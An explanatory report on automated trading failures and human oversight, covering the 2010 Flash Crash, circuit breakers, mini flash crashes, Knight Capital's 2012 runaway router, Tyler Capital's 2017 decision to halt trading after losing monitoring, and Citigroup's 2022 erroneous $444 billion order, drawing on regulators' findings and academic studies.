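Five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London. They accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. On 6 May his program had kept large sell orders near the market price and moved them constantly to avoid a trade. The CFTC calculated that these orders made up 20% to 29% of all sell orders in the E-mini. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016.

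The plea established that Sarao had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash. He switched the program off at about 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall, and had used similar methods on many other days without a crash. Aldrich and colleagues judged it highly unlikely that his spoofing was the cause. It may have discouraged some buyers when the market was already short of them. The case is stronger evidence of poor surveillance than of what caused the crash, because the exchange had questioned Sarao about his orders beforehand and he still went on trading for years afterwards.

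The best-supported explanation combines the fund's order, a market with few buyers and the withdrawal of firms that might have bought. The remaining dispute is mainly about how much each contributed. Berman's team needed three months to assemble comparable order data for shares, and was warned that an exact millisecond record was impossible. Since investigators needed months to establish what happened, staff on duty could not have worked it out in ten minutes.

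### Circuit breakers since 2010

The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered on 6 May 2010 because, after 2:30 p.m., it required a 20% fall in the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies, and the Dow never fell that far. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC described plans to pause trading in individual shares, and the pauses began in June. The exchanges later replaced the pauses with price bands, known as limit up-limit down, and lowered the market-wide thresholds.

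| Safeguard | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Single-share pause (2010) | Price moves 10% within five minutes | Five-minute pause |
| Price bands (from 2013) | Quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | Five-minute pause; no trades outside the band at any time |
| Market-wide breaker (revised 2013) | S&P 500 falls 7%, then 13%, below the previous close | 15-minute pause each time, except late in the day |
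| Market-wide breaker (revised 2013) | S&P 500 falls 20% | Trading ends for the day |

For large companies, the band usually extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. This band would have prevented trades at a penny. The S&P 500 was down about 8.6% at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so the revised market-wide breaker would also have stopped trading. It was first used in March 2020, when market falls at the start of the pandemic triggered it on four days.

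The bands had a much harder test on 24 August 2015, when fears about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. The bands kept individual prices from collapsing in seconds, as prices had in 2010, but the pauses made funds harder to value. Market makers value a fund from the prices of the shares it holds, and they could not do this reliably when some of those shares were paused or had not yet opened. Many stopped quoting or left very wide gaps between their buying and selling prices. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by about 26% while the index was down little more than 5%.

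That morning also weakens the case for floor specialists. They opened many New York shares by hand because the expected price moves were too large for the automatic opening, and the resulting delays left market makers elsewhere without the prices they needed. Human judgement may have steadied single shares in 2010, but it became a bottleneck when hundreds needed attention at once.

Automatic safeguards can fail, so people have to watch them as well as the trading programs they restrain. On 3 June 2024 an error in the software that published the price bands set off pauses in about 40 shares on the New York exchanges. Some trades in the most expensive class of share in Berkshire Hathaway, an investment company, went through at $185.10, although the shares had been worth more than $600,000 each. Trading in that class stopped for nearly two hours while people dealt with the fault, and the exchange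 cancelled the trades. Unlike in 2010, the error was easy to recognise, and the rest of the market carried on. But every exchange relied on the same source for its bands, so one software fault could affect them all.

### Price movements too fast for anyone to stop

The Flash Crash lasted long enough for people to make decisions during it, but many smaller crashes are too short for that. Nanex, a market data firm, identified sudden price moves of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, all in one direction over more than ten trades. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) adopts this definition, and *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) notes that these crashes usually affect one share at a time.

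Johnson and colleagues counted 18,520 of these crashes and upward spikes between 2006 and early 2011, or about 14 per trading day. In a 2013 paper, they argued that markets behave differently on timescales shorter than about one second, where people can no longer take part and algorithms react only to one another. They noted that a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that the king is in danger.

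Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 such events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US shares. The number of events is better established than their cause. Large price jumps tended to go with small trading volumes, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened before an event began. This points to a brief shortage of orders on one side of the market, which any trader can cause by cancelling orders or sending a large one. In 2007 and 2008, a single large order triggered 60% of such events. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it does not matter whether the trader is a person or a program, though they don't rule out other mechanisms.

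Their two totals also do not show that the problem nearly tripled. American Airlines shares had 444 events on one day in January 2021, when small investors were driving up the prices of several shares. Without those events, the 2021 total would be 1,017. The two samples also had only 81 shares in common. Busier trading may raise the count too, since it makes more than ten trades within 1.5 seconds more likely.

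Most of these events do little harm beyond the trades made during them, but no number of staff could interrupt one. Even the five-second alerts that European rules require would arrive after it had ended. Circuit breakers rarely help, because a move of 1% or 2% usually stays well inside a 5% price band. The firm that sends a large order can prevent some of these events by using a pre-trade control that compares the order's size with the number of shares on offer near the current price.

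## Knight Capital's 45 minutes on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker and market maker in Jersey City, handled roughly 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of its programs traded hundreds of millions of shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Unlike a mini flash crash, the failure lasted long enough for people to step in. It went on for about 45 minutes, and staff noticed it near the start.

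The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC wanted to establish which rules Knight had broken, so the order has a lot of detail on missing controls and very little on why employees acted as they did.

### How the router went wrong

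The program at fault was a router called SMARS. It received parent orders from other parts of Knight's system and sent child orders to market until each parent order was complete. In July 2012 Knight prepared new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that would handle small investors' orders from 1 August.

The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. The programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order. On a server with the new code, "yes" meant that the order belonged to the new programme, but on a server with the old code it still switched on Power Peg.

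Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped it from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. After that, Power Peg would keep sending orders if anything switched it on.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg. If a customer wanted 500 shares and the router bought them 100 at a time, it should have stopped after five purchases, but the eighth server would have kept buying as fast as it could send orders. Another part of Knight's system registered that the parent orders were complete, but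 it had no link to pass this on to the router.

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders. They produced more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 per parent order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74.

### The emails before the open

Some orders for the new programme came in for trading before the official open. At about 8:01 a.m. they caused an internal system to start emailing a group of Knight's staff. The emails named the router and described an error, "Power Peg disabled". The system had sent 97 of them by 9:30, slightly more than one a minute. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the fault.

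The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the event by making these messages part of its monitoring. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. The software engineer John Allspaw objects in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013) that the SEC's order left out who was on the mailing list and why the system used email at all. The order also omits how many such messages arrived on a normal day. If staff usually received hundreds of harmless ones, another 97 would hardly have stood out.

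The emails were also poorly worded. To see why they mattered, a reader had to remember a function the firm had stopped using nine years earlier, and could easily take "disabled" as good news. Still, these 89 minutes were the best chance anyone had that morning to prevent the loss. One person assigned to investigate router errors might have been enough, while ten more people on the mailing list would probably have ignored the emails like everyone else.

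### What staff saw and tried after 9:30

As soon as the market opened, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled order. Knight had given this account a limit of $2 million, counting purchases and short sales together. It had not connected the limit to any automatic control, so the orders continued after the account passed $2 million. The unwanted positions eventually came to $6.65 billion, more than 3,300 times the limit.

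Staff were watching through PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool, which had several weaknesses:

- It showed positions only after the trades had taken place.
- It raised no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and relied entirely on people to notice a problem.
- It did not display the limits, so a viewer had to know them already.
- It fell behind when trading was heavy, as it was that morning, and its reports became inaccurate.

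The account also mixed trades from several sources, so staff who saw the total growing could not quickly tell which program was responsible.

The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), reported that exchange officials called Knight around 9:35 about unusual price swings in dozens of stocks. Knight's traders and their supervisors had trouble locating the problem. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that some employees had sent alarmed messages to managers in the first minutes.

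Knight had no supervisory procedures for an incident like this. It relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the fault while the router kept trading. The team went through eight sets of software before finding the cause, according to Gulf News' *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, an online account that its writer calls second- or third-hand, adds that staff first suspected new and experimental trading algorithms and shut those off. This account differs from the SEC's on basic facts such as the number of servers.

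In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made things worse because orders with the flag set to "yes" were still coming in, and these servers now had only the old code, so they started running Power Peg too.

Kitchen Soap defends the decision to return to the last working version as a normal response to trouble after a software change. It would probably have worked on most days. The new code seemed the most likely cause, but the problem came from a server that had never received it. More engineers with the same information might well have made the same choice.

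### Why nobody stopped the router sooner

Staff could have disconnected the router without first diagnosing the fault, but they needed to know they were allowed to. The SEC found that Knight lacked clear guidance for its technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system.

Knight's staff also had reasons to hesitate before halting trading. *Why Knight won't be the only one* (Cendrowski, 2012) explains that high-frequency traders can stop whenever they like, but market makers have to stay in the market unless there is a major error. Knight also still had to fill its customers' genuine orders. A few weeks later, its chief executive, Tom Joyce, argued that a fault in one trading area shouldn't shut down an entire firm (*Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches*, Los Angeles Times, 2012). But Knight's SMARS router accounted for about 1% of trading in US-listed shares,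 compared with 10% for the whole firm, so turning off the router alone might have left most of the business running.

These reasons could explain a delay of a few minutes, but 45 is much harder to explain. Perhaps Knight had no switch that worked on the router. Markets Media reported that an executive at Citadel, a rival firm, said a kill switch was either missing or had failed. It's also uncertain who ended the trading. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the exchange called several times before deciding to shut Knight off, whereas the SEC describes Knight as stopping the orders.

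Fear of criticism may also delay a decision to stop a system. Allspaw (2019) compares Knight with the New York Stock Exchange, which found a fault in its systems in July 2015 and chose to stop trading for about three hours. Critics said the halt was unnecessary. Staff who expect blame for a false alarm tend to wait for more evidence, and waiting was extremely expensive at Knight. A firm can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance who may stop a system and which signs justify doing so.

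### How fast the damage grew

Knight made 4 million executions in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. Its unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that pace the 33 Account would have passed its limit in less than one second. The eventual loss works out to about $10 million a minute.

The loss per minute is an average, and the true rate varied. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that trading on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. It peaked at 9:58, at about six times the usual volume, then fell sharply and was nearly normal by 10:15. These figures include other firms' trades, but they suggest Knight traded much more slowly in the opening minutes than half an hour later.

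Knight also didn't know its loss when the router stopped. Its purchases had pushed up the prices of many stocks, and it seems to have lost the money when it sold them at lower prices, according to The New York Times (2012). The Business Standard's *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012) reported that the firm held about $7 billion of stocks at one point and had cut this to $4.6 billion by the end of the day. Goldman Sachs then agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. A smaller discount would have reduced the loss per minute, even if the 45 minutes had gone the same way. The $461.1 million in Knight Capital's own results also includes later related costs.

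The loss nearly destroyed Knight. Within a week, investors put in $400 million for 73% of the firm. It merged with another trading firm the following year.

### More watchers or an automatic limit?

The averages give a rough estimate of how much Knight would have saved by stopping earlier. The table assumes that Knight's positions grew at a steady pace and that it would have lost about 7% of their value, as it eventually did.

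| When trading stops | Unwanted positions | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit, after about one second | $2 million | about $140,000 |
| After one minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| After five minutes, about when the exchange called | $739 million | $51 million |
| After 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The estimated losses for the early stops are probably too high, because trading started slowly and smaller positions move prices less. Even so, Knight would have lost far less by stopping after one second than after five minutes.

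Extra people watching PMON would have saved Knight very little time, because senior staff saw the positions at the open and the exchange called five minutes later. More engineers might have found the fault sooner by splitting up the search. But even if a larger team had found the fault and stopped the router in five minutes, the firm could still have lost tens of millions of dollars.

The SEC found that Knight broke the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send, partly because it had not linked capital limits to order entry. With that link, Knight's systems would have automatically refused new orders once the firm passed a limit. Certain strategies in one of Knight's trading groups already shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a note on the SEC's order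 by the law firm WilmerHale, lists reliance on human monitoring instead of automated alerts among the violations. Knight paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the rule.

How much an automatic limit would have saved depends on where Knight set it. A hard block at $2 million might have been impractical, because the 33 Account collected trades from several sources and could perhaps have exceeded $2 million on an ordinary busy day. The SEC wanted a limit for the whole firm, which would have been far higher. At its average pace, the router would have reached a $500 million limit in a little over three minutes, and the loss would have been about $35 million. That is far less than the $460 million Knight lost, but an alert employee with the authority to disconnect the router could have done as well.

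A limit that used PMON's figures would have lagged along with them, so the limit has to count orders before they leave the firm. A loss limit could have reacted later than a position limit, because while the router was pushing up the price of a stock, the shares it had already bought would have appeared to be gaining value.

The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), which opens with Knight's loss, calls for controls at every step of trading. FindKnowDo's *Chicago Fed Letter* summarises the proposed controls, which include position and loss limits, a kill switch and a cap on how many orders a firm can send in a given period. An order cap might have suited this case well, because the number of orders was abnormal before the positions became large.

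The SEC also suggested comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it. This control fits the fault best because it could have stopped the 500-share order at the sixth purchase, without anyone having to choose the right dollar limit. Knight checked orders for errors mainly before they reached the router, and the 212 parent orders were genuine. It also capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but the cap did not cover orders that, like these, arrived before the open for the opening auction.

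Brokers and exchanges had doubts about automatic stops. BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012) reports that at an SEC meeting that October, the technology chief of the broker TD Ameritrade said market makers and exchanges that notice unusual trading should in some cases have a "human discussion" before cutting a broker off. The executive argued that shutting TD Ameritrade off automatically would destabilise the market. The Flash Crash gives the argument some support, since firms' automatic stops deepened the fall in shares that day. At Knight, though, people discussed the problem in several phone calls and the router kept trading. SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology* records that everyone on the panel supported kill switches but that they couldn't agree on how to build them.

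A limit on a single router avoids much of this problem because it stops far less trading than a switch that turns off the whole firm. People would still have to decide when it was safe to restart, but they could take their time.

### The case for a second technician

Extra staff time would have helped most before trading began. The SEC argued that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server and prevented the event. Checking eight servers should take minutes, and Knight had several days between the start of the installation and 1 August. Panellists at the October meeting also considered peer review throughout development the best way to reduce software errors.

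Kitchen Soap replies that no review guarantees safety. It cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose committee found gaps in the Space Shuttle's software even though NASA spent $100 million a year maintaining it. That is a good reason not to expect perfect code, but checking that eight servers have the same version is much easier than making code perfect.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* says the technician used a script that skipped a server it could not reach and still reported success. If this is true, a second technician who only read the script's report would also have approved the installation. The second check has to be of the servers themselves, and a program could do it as well as a person.

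It is also risky to draw too much from one person's slip. In experiments reported in *Choosing remedies after accidents*, by Morris, Moore and Sim, many participants who had an "if only" thought about an accident then chose remedies aimed at human behaviour, even where those remedies were not otherwise appealing. "If only someone had checked the eighth server" is such a thought. A second technician could have prevented this accident, but a control on the router's output could also have limited the damage from faults that nobody had thought to look for.

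Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm restricted that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight also had many people reviewing its controls: the compliance department, a supervisory control group, and business and technology staff. Eight senior employees signed statements for the chief executive. The first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. Staff disagreed about whether some later reviews had to judge the controls or only confirm that they existed. None of the reviews covered whether Knight needed protection against a router malfunction, and extra reviewers with the same instructions would probably have missed that question too.

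## Tyler Capital's loss of monitoring in 2017

In February 2017, staff at Tyler Capital, a small London trading firm, shut down a trading system that was working normally because they had lost their fast connection to it and could no longer watch it closely. Knight's staff, by contrast, had left a faulty router running for 45 minutes while they searched for the cause.

Tyler Capital trades with its own money, mainly in futures on CME's exchange. According to Min and Borch, it has relied entirely on machine learning since 2014. The system works out its own strategies from market data, so traders no longer devise them for programmers to code. The firm had about 50 staff when Min and Borch studied it. WatersTechnology's *Prop Shop Culture*, a profile from about 2016 of the firm's technology chief, gives a headcount of 75 in London and Singapore, so the firm may have been larger at the time of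 the incident.

A firm has more reason to watch a system that finds its own strategies. Borch (2022) warns in *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* that such a system could teach itself to make money in unethical or illegal ways, and that its opacity makes it hard to set the right controls. Hansen and Borch (2021) drew on 182 interviews for *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* and concluded that firms use machine-learning models to reduce uncertainty about markets but take on a more profound kind in the process. Live monitoring only partly solves this problem, since it can show what the system is doing but not why.

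### How the researchers studied the firm

Min, Borch and their colleagues held their 189 interviews at 141 institutions between September 2017 and December 2020. Most interviews were at firms that specialise in algorithmic trading. At Tyler Capital, they interviewed 18 people in 23 sessions, visited three times for a couple of days each and read 324 pages of internal documents, including incident reports.

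Few trading firms allow this much access, and Tyler Capital also agreed to let the researchers name it. Min and Borch suggest that its managers may have hoped to set a standard for the industry. That hope would also give them a reason to show the firm at its best. The researchers checked what people told them against documents and other interviews, but their interviews at the firm began nine months after the incident, so they had to rely on people's memories and the firm's own records. They also think Tyler Capital has probably gone further than most of its competitors in organising itself for reliability, so its response is better evidence of what a careful firm can do than of what trading firms usually do.

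### The cut cables

The trading system ran on a server in CME's data centre in Aurora, Illinois. Staff in London watched and managed it through an outside network company, which had two high-speed cables under the Atlantic. The company kept the cables far apart, but a ship dragging its anchor cut both.

One anchor made both cables fail, so their failures were not independent. Two cables had seemed safe because independent failures would rarely coincide. If each cable failed on one random day a year, both would fail on the same day only about once in 365 years.

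The server was next to the exchange, so it kept trading without the cables. Staff in London learned from an automatic alert that they had lost their monitoring capacity. The head of trading then led the firm's prewritten procedure, working with its engineers, the network company and CME to look for the cause, assess the effect on the business and turn on a manual monitoring tool from CME. This tool was slightly slower than the lost connection. The head of trading decided that the tool was not good enough and used the kill switch almost 30 minutes after the firm learned of the problem.

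The network came back about twelve hours later. Staff then checked the whole system, reconciled all the orders, and kept a backup network running for another twelve hours. They also reviewed what caused the incident and how well they had handled it.

After the anchor hit the cables, the firm had the same ratio of staff to algorithms, but the staff could suddenly see much less. More people in London would not have restored the monitoring. The firm benefited more from having an alert that covered the monitoring itself and from deciding in advance how to respond, which Knight had not done.

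The half hour was the weak point because the system kept trading throughout. At Knight's average rate of loss, 30 minutes would have cost about $300 million, though staff would probably have acted faster against a runaway program.

Even so, they spent part of the time on a diagnosis they may not have needed. If losing proper monitoring is reason enough to stop, they could have stopped as soon as they got the alert and looked for the cause afterwards. The firm could also have programmed the server in Illinois to stop trading after, say, ten seconds without contact from London. Min and Borch suggest that reliability at these speeds may require comprehensive automated support. But an automatic stop would also react to brief network faults, so the firm would sometimes leave the market unnecessarily.

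A kill switch also needs a connection, so some slower route to Illinois must have survived, or someone there must have acted for the firm. A stop built into the server would have worked even if the anchor had cut off all contact.

### The cost of stopping

Min and Borch note that trading firms routinely use the kill switch when they are losing too much money, but Tyler Capital used it when it had lost only its monitoring. In effect, the firm followed the rule that a system should not run if staff cannot watch it properly.

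The rule kept Tyler Capital from trading for about twelve hours. Min and Borch do not estimate the lost earnings, but an invented example shows what the firm had to weigh. Suppose a firm earns $200,000 in twelve hours and its system develops a serious fault once a year on average. The chance of a fault in any twelve hours is then about 1 in 730, so stopping pays on average only if an unwatched fault would cost at least $146 million more than a watched one.

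Knight's loss shows that a firm can lose that much, but hard blocks on positions could keep a small firm's losses far lower. The slower CME tool would also have caught some faults. On these assumptions, the firm would give up more money by stopping than it could expect to save.

This calculation leaves out several reasons to stop anyway. A firm that trades its owners' money may not survive one very large loss, so the average result is a poor guide. Position limits also do little to prevent market manipulation, which can involve small positions and still get a firm into serious trouble with regulators.

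Third, if staff had kept trading with the slower tool and nothing had gone wrong, they would have found it easier to do the same in later outages, perhaps with worse monitoring. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes this drift, in which people come to see an unsafe practice as normal because it has not yet led to disaster, and argues that it is now happening in AI development. The term "normalization of deviance" comes from a study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. A fixed rule makes such drift less likely because staff don't have to argue for caution each time.

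But competition discourages firms from taking time to manage risk. Bouvard and Lee (2019) modeled firms that race for trading opportunities and lose time whenever they manage risk. As some firms put speed first, the others face more time pressure and have more reason to do the same. Each firm acts in its own interest, but the overall result is inefficient. The model covers delays within normal trading, whereas Tyler Capital stopped trading altogether, but the firm faced a similar problem because competitors with working connections could take the trades it gave up.

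### The simulated failure of 2018

In the autumn of 2018 Tyler Capital hired a leading US law firm to run a two-part exercise. The first part simulated a disaster in which several failures made the system's strategies interact badly. In the simulation, the system built up large, aggressive positions and set off a market panic while Tyler's usual monitoring was not working properly. The second part was a mock litigation, in which Tyler had to answer the kind of questions regulators would ask after such an event.

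European rules require "appropriate" stress testing but leave firms to decide what that means, so Tyler Capital could probably have complied by doing much less. The lawyers concluded that the protections around the system were "extremely strong". The firm still formalised and strengthened some of its monitoring procedures.

The lawyers' verdict is weak evidence because Tyler Capital was paying them. The engineers had to relax some controls to make the disaster possible, which may be better evidence because it suggests that the normal controls would have blocked it. But this applies only to a failure that someone had imagined, and the danger at Knight came from an old function that everyone had overlooked.

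Exercises like this are useful because some organisations can't risk learning from real mistakes. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book on how organisations avoid failures, describes how early researchers became interested in its central puzzle, groups whose first error could also be their last. According to Limn, a former technology chief at another large trading firm occasionally shut down trading machines to see how staff coped. This tests how people respond to a real breakdown, which a planned scenario may not, but the firm loses some trading each time.

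### Normal accidents and high-reliability organisations

Min and Borch use the cable incident to compare two theories of why complex technology fails. One is Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which they also apply to the Flash Crash. Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems with two properties:

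- **Complex interactions:** the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that staff cannot see or quickly understand.
- **Tight coupling:** each part depends directly on the output of another, with so little slack that people have hardly any chance to step in.

Such accidents can happen even if nobody makes a mistake. Adding safety devices may not help, because they make the system more complex and can make people overconfident. Perrow thought society should give up some technologies whose risks outweigh their benefits, and saw a clear case for closing every nuclear plant in the United States.

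Min and Borch find both properties in automated markets. US shares trade on 13 national exchanges and more than 40 other venues, and programs that watch one venue can react within milliseconds to what happens on another.

Research on high-reliability organisations is more optimistic. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) studied aircraft carriers, whose crews do dangerous, tightly coupled work under severe time pressure. They challenged the view that most such organisations will eventually fail spectacularly. Later researchers identified five habits that high-reliability organisations share. Staff look for and report small failures, distrust simple explanations, pay close attention to daily operations, prepare to recover from trouble, and let the person with the most relevant expertise decide, regardless of rank.

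Min and Borch see all five in Tyler Capital's response. Their example of the last is that the head of trading led the response, not the machine-learning experts. But a head of trading is presumably senior anyway, so this doesn't show that the firm would let a junior engineer overrule a manager.

The theories differ on whether good management can prevent serious accidents or only make them rarer. A clean record does little to settle this, because a firm that averaged one serious accident every 50 years would still have about a 75% chance of having none between 2003, when Tyler Capital was founded, and 2017. An accident might not settle it either, since one side could blame poor management and the other could call it inevitable. Min and Borch take a middle position, expecting good practice to make accidents less likely but accepting that this does not refute Perrow.

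Another problem with the optimistic research is that most of its model organisations are public bodies with few competitors, as Min and Borch point out. Unlike a navy that suspends flights, a trading firm loses income when it stops trading. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the conclusions of this research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) draws on the same research for managing AI agents.

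Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both theories for narrow definitions and for confusing reliability with safety. The difference mattered in the cable incident, when the server in Illinois reliably kept doing its job and staff made the firm safer by turning it off.

### When careful firms withdraw together

Min and Borch mainly object that both theories pay too little attention to what happens between organisations. Precautions that protect each firm can make the whole market less stable when many firms withdraw at once, as in the Flash Crash.

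If other firms adopted Tyler Capital's rule of stopping when they lose monitoring, one network failure could stop many of them at once. Most algorithmic trading firms rely on outside network companies, and some presumably share the same one. Suppose 20 firms each supply 4% of the orders in a market. If one loses its monitoring and stops, the market loses 4% of its orders. If 15 of them follow the same rule and depend on the same cables, a cable failure removes 60%, and the resulting price swings could push the remaining firms past their own limits.

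Min and Borch still want firms to adopt high-reliability practices, but they also want regulators to deal with the connections between firms. For example, they suggest limiting trading with borrowed money, although they acknowledge that earlier rules on borrowing did not reduce disruptions caused by technical faults. Regulators could also find out how many firms depend on each network company, and so how many might have to stop at the same time.

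A firm that loses its fast monitoring may also be able to stay in the market by cutting its orders to a level that staff can follow with a slower tool. It would need to work out that level and test it before an outage, when staff have time to think.

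## Citigroup's unstaffed monitoring desk on 2 May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading company meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created an order for $444 billion. Nobody was on duty at the desk that normally watched the trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares in just under 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest.

Two British regulators investigated, and Citigroup settled with both. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) concentrates on the incident. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the central bank's supervisory arm, also covers four years of earlier problems with the company's controls. Both notices record who was on duty and which alerts those people received, details that the SEC's order on Knight Capital mostly omits.

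### How $58 million became $444 billion

Britain had a public holiday on 2 May 2022, but exchanges on the Continent were open. A client had asked to sell futures on a world share index, and a trader decided to offset part of the risk by selling a basket, a single order covering many companies' shares. A spreadsheet tool that could have built the basket was unavailable, so at 8:54 a.m. the trader typed the order into the order management system, which has separate fields for a value in dollars and a number of index units. The trader put 58 million in the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks in 13 countries.

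The trader checked the order's size in only one field on the screen. That field normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price, but the price feed was down and the software used -1 instead. The field showed -58,000,000, and the trader saw the 58 million they expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 a pop-up window listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at once, and the trader could override every soft block with one click, without scrolling. Reading all 711 at two seconds each would have taken 24 minutes. The most useful warning, a soft block on baskets above $100 million, was at the bottom of the list and did not show the basket's value because market data were missing. The missing data thus weakened two checks that might have seemed separate, much as one anchor cut both of Tyler Capital's cables.

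After the override, the trader had to confirm the order in another pop-up. It showed a total of about $196 billion, the value left after the hard blocks, and the trader clicked "OK". Poor design explains this click less well, because the figure was more than 3,000 times the intended value and appeared in a short table. The Bank of England describes the trader as experienced.

Experience may have made the click more likely, because people who see a warning many times for harmless reasons tend to stop reading it. In November 2020, another order from the same desk had gone wrong after a trader closed a pop-up containing a relevant warning. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, that trader explained that the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

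### What each control stopped

The FCA followed the basket through Citigroup's systems.

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks in the order management system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected on reaching the algorithmic trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted by the algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after they had begun to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
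| Never suspended, and open until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The last two values add up to $1.4 billion less than the $189 billion the algorithm accepted, and that difference matches the amount sold. Nearly all of the 284 orders had sold something by the time the trader cancelled.

The hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The Prudential Regulation Authority counts 65 hard-block messages for 58 stopped orders. Both counts can be right, because an order that broke both limits would have produced two messages. The seven orders rejected at the next stage failed because of missing data and closed markets, not because of their size.

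The algorithm aimed at the volume-weighted average price and spread its sales over the rest of the day. This schedule probably reduced the damage as much as any limit did. The company sold 24 times what the trader had intended, but only 0.3% of the basket.

Four automatic controls then suspended orders while they were trading. One stopped sales of a share whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. Staff had raised its threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. This control suspended only eight orders. Both regulators conclude that the 5% threshold would have reduced the sales, and the Prudential Regulation Authority thinks it would have done so significantly.

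An index of large European companies outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes. The Nordic markets fell further, by about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden, according to a disciplinary decision reproduced in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*. Nasdaq, which runs those exchanges, found that Citigroup was the largest seller and had triggered the fall. Prices there recovered after about seven minutes, apparently before the trader cancelled the orders, perhaps because automatic controls had already suspended most of them. Citigroup lost $48 million. Magyar Nemzeti Bank's *ESMA puts forward expectations towards effective circuit breaker implementation* reports that ESMA later issued guidance on circuit breakers partly because of this crash.

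### Three teams and one busy desk

Citigroup had three teams that could have caught the mistake while the algorithm was selling. The Algorithmic Service Desk, part of the technology division, monitored orders that the bank's own traders gave to its algorithms. Its staff were on scheduled leave and had handed over their duties at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up appeared. The FCA also found that one of the desk's posts had been vacant for a year, although the company had tried to fill it.

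The Electronic Execution desk was covering, under what both regulators call a "general understanding" that it would step in whenever the other desk was empty. It normally looked after orders from outside clients and did not usually monitor suspensions of the bank's own orders. One member of the desk had the job of covering that morning, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

Within six seconds of the algorithm's start, 284 alerts appeared in the monitoring software, one for each order above $25 million. Anyone looking at the display could also see that they all came from one desk and one trader. Electronic Execution did not pass the alerts on. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned trading desks around the bank and read news services to find the cause, which was already visible in their own monitoring software. They learned of Citigroup's part from a senior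 manager after the trader had cancelled.

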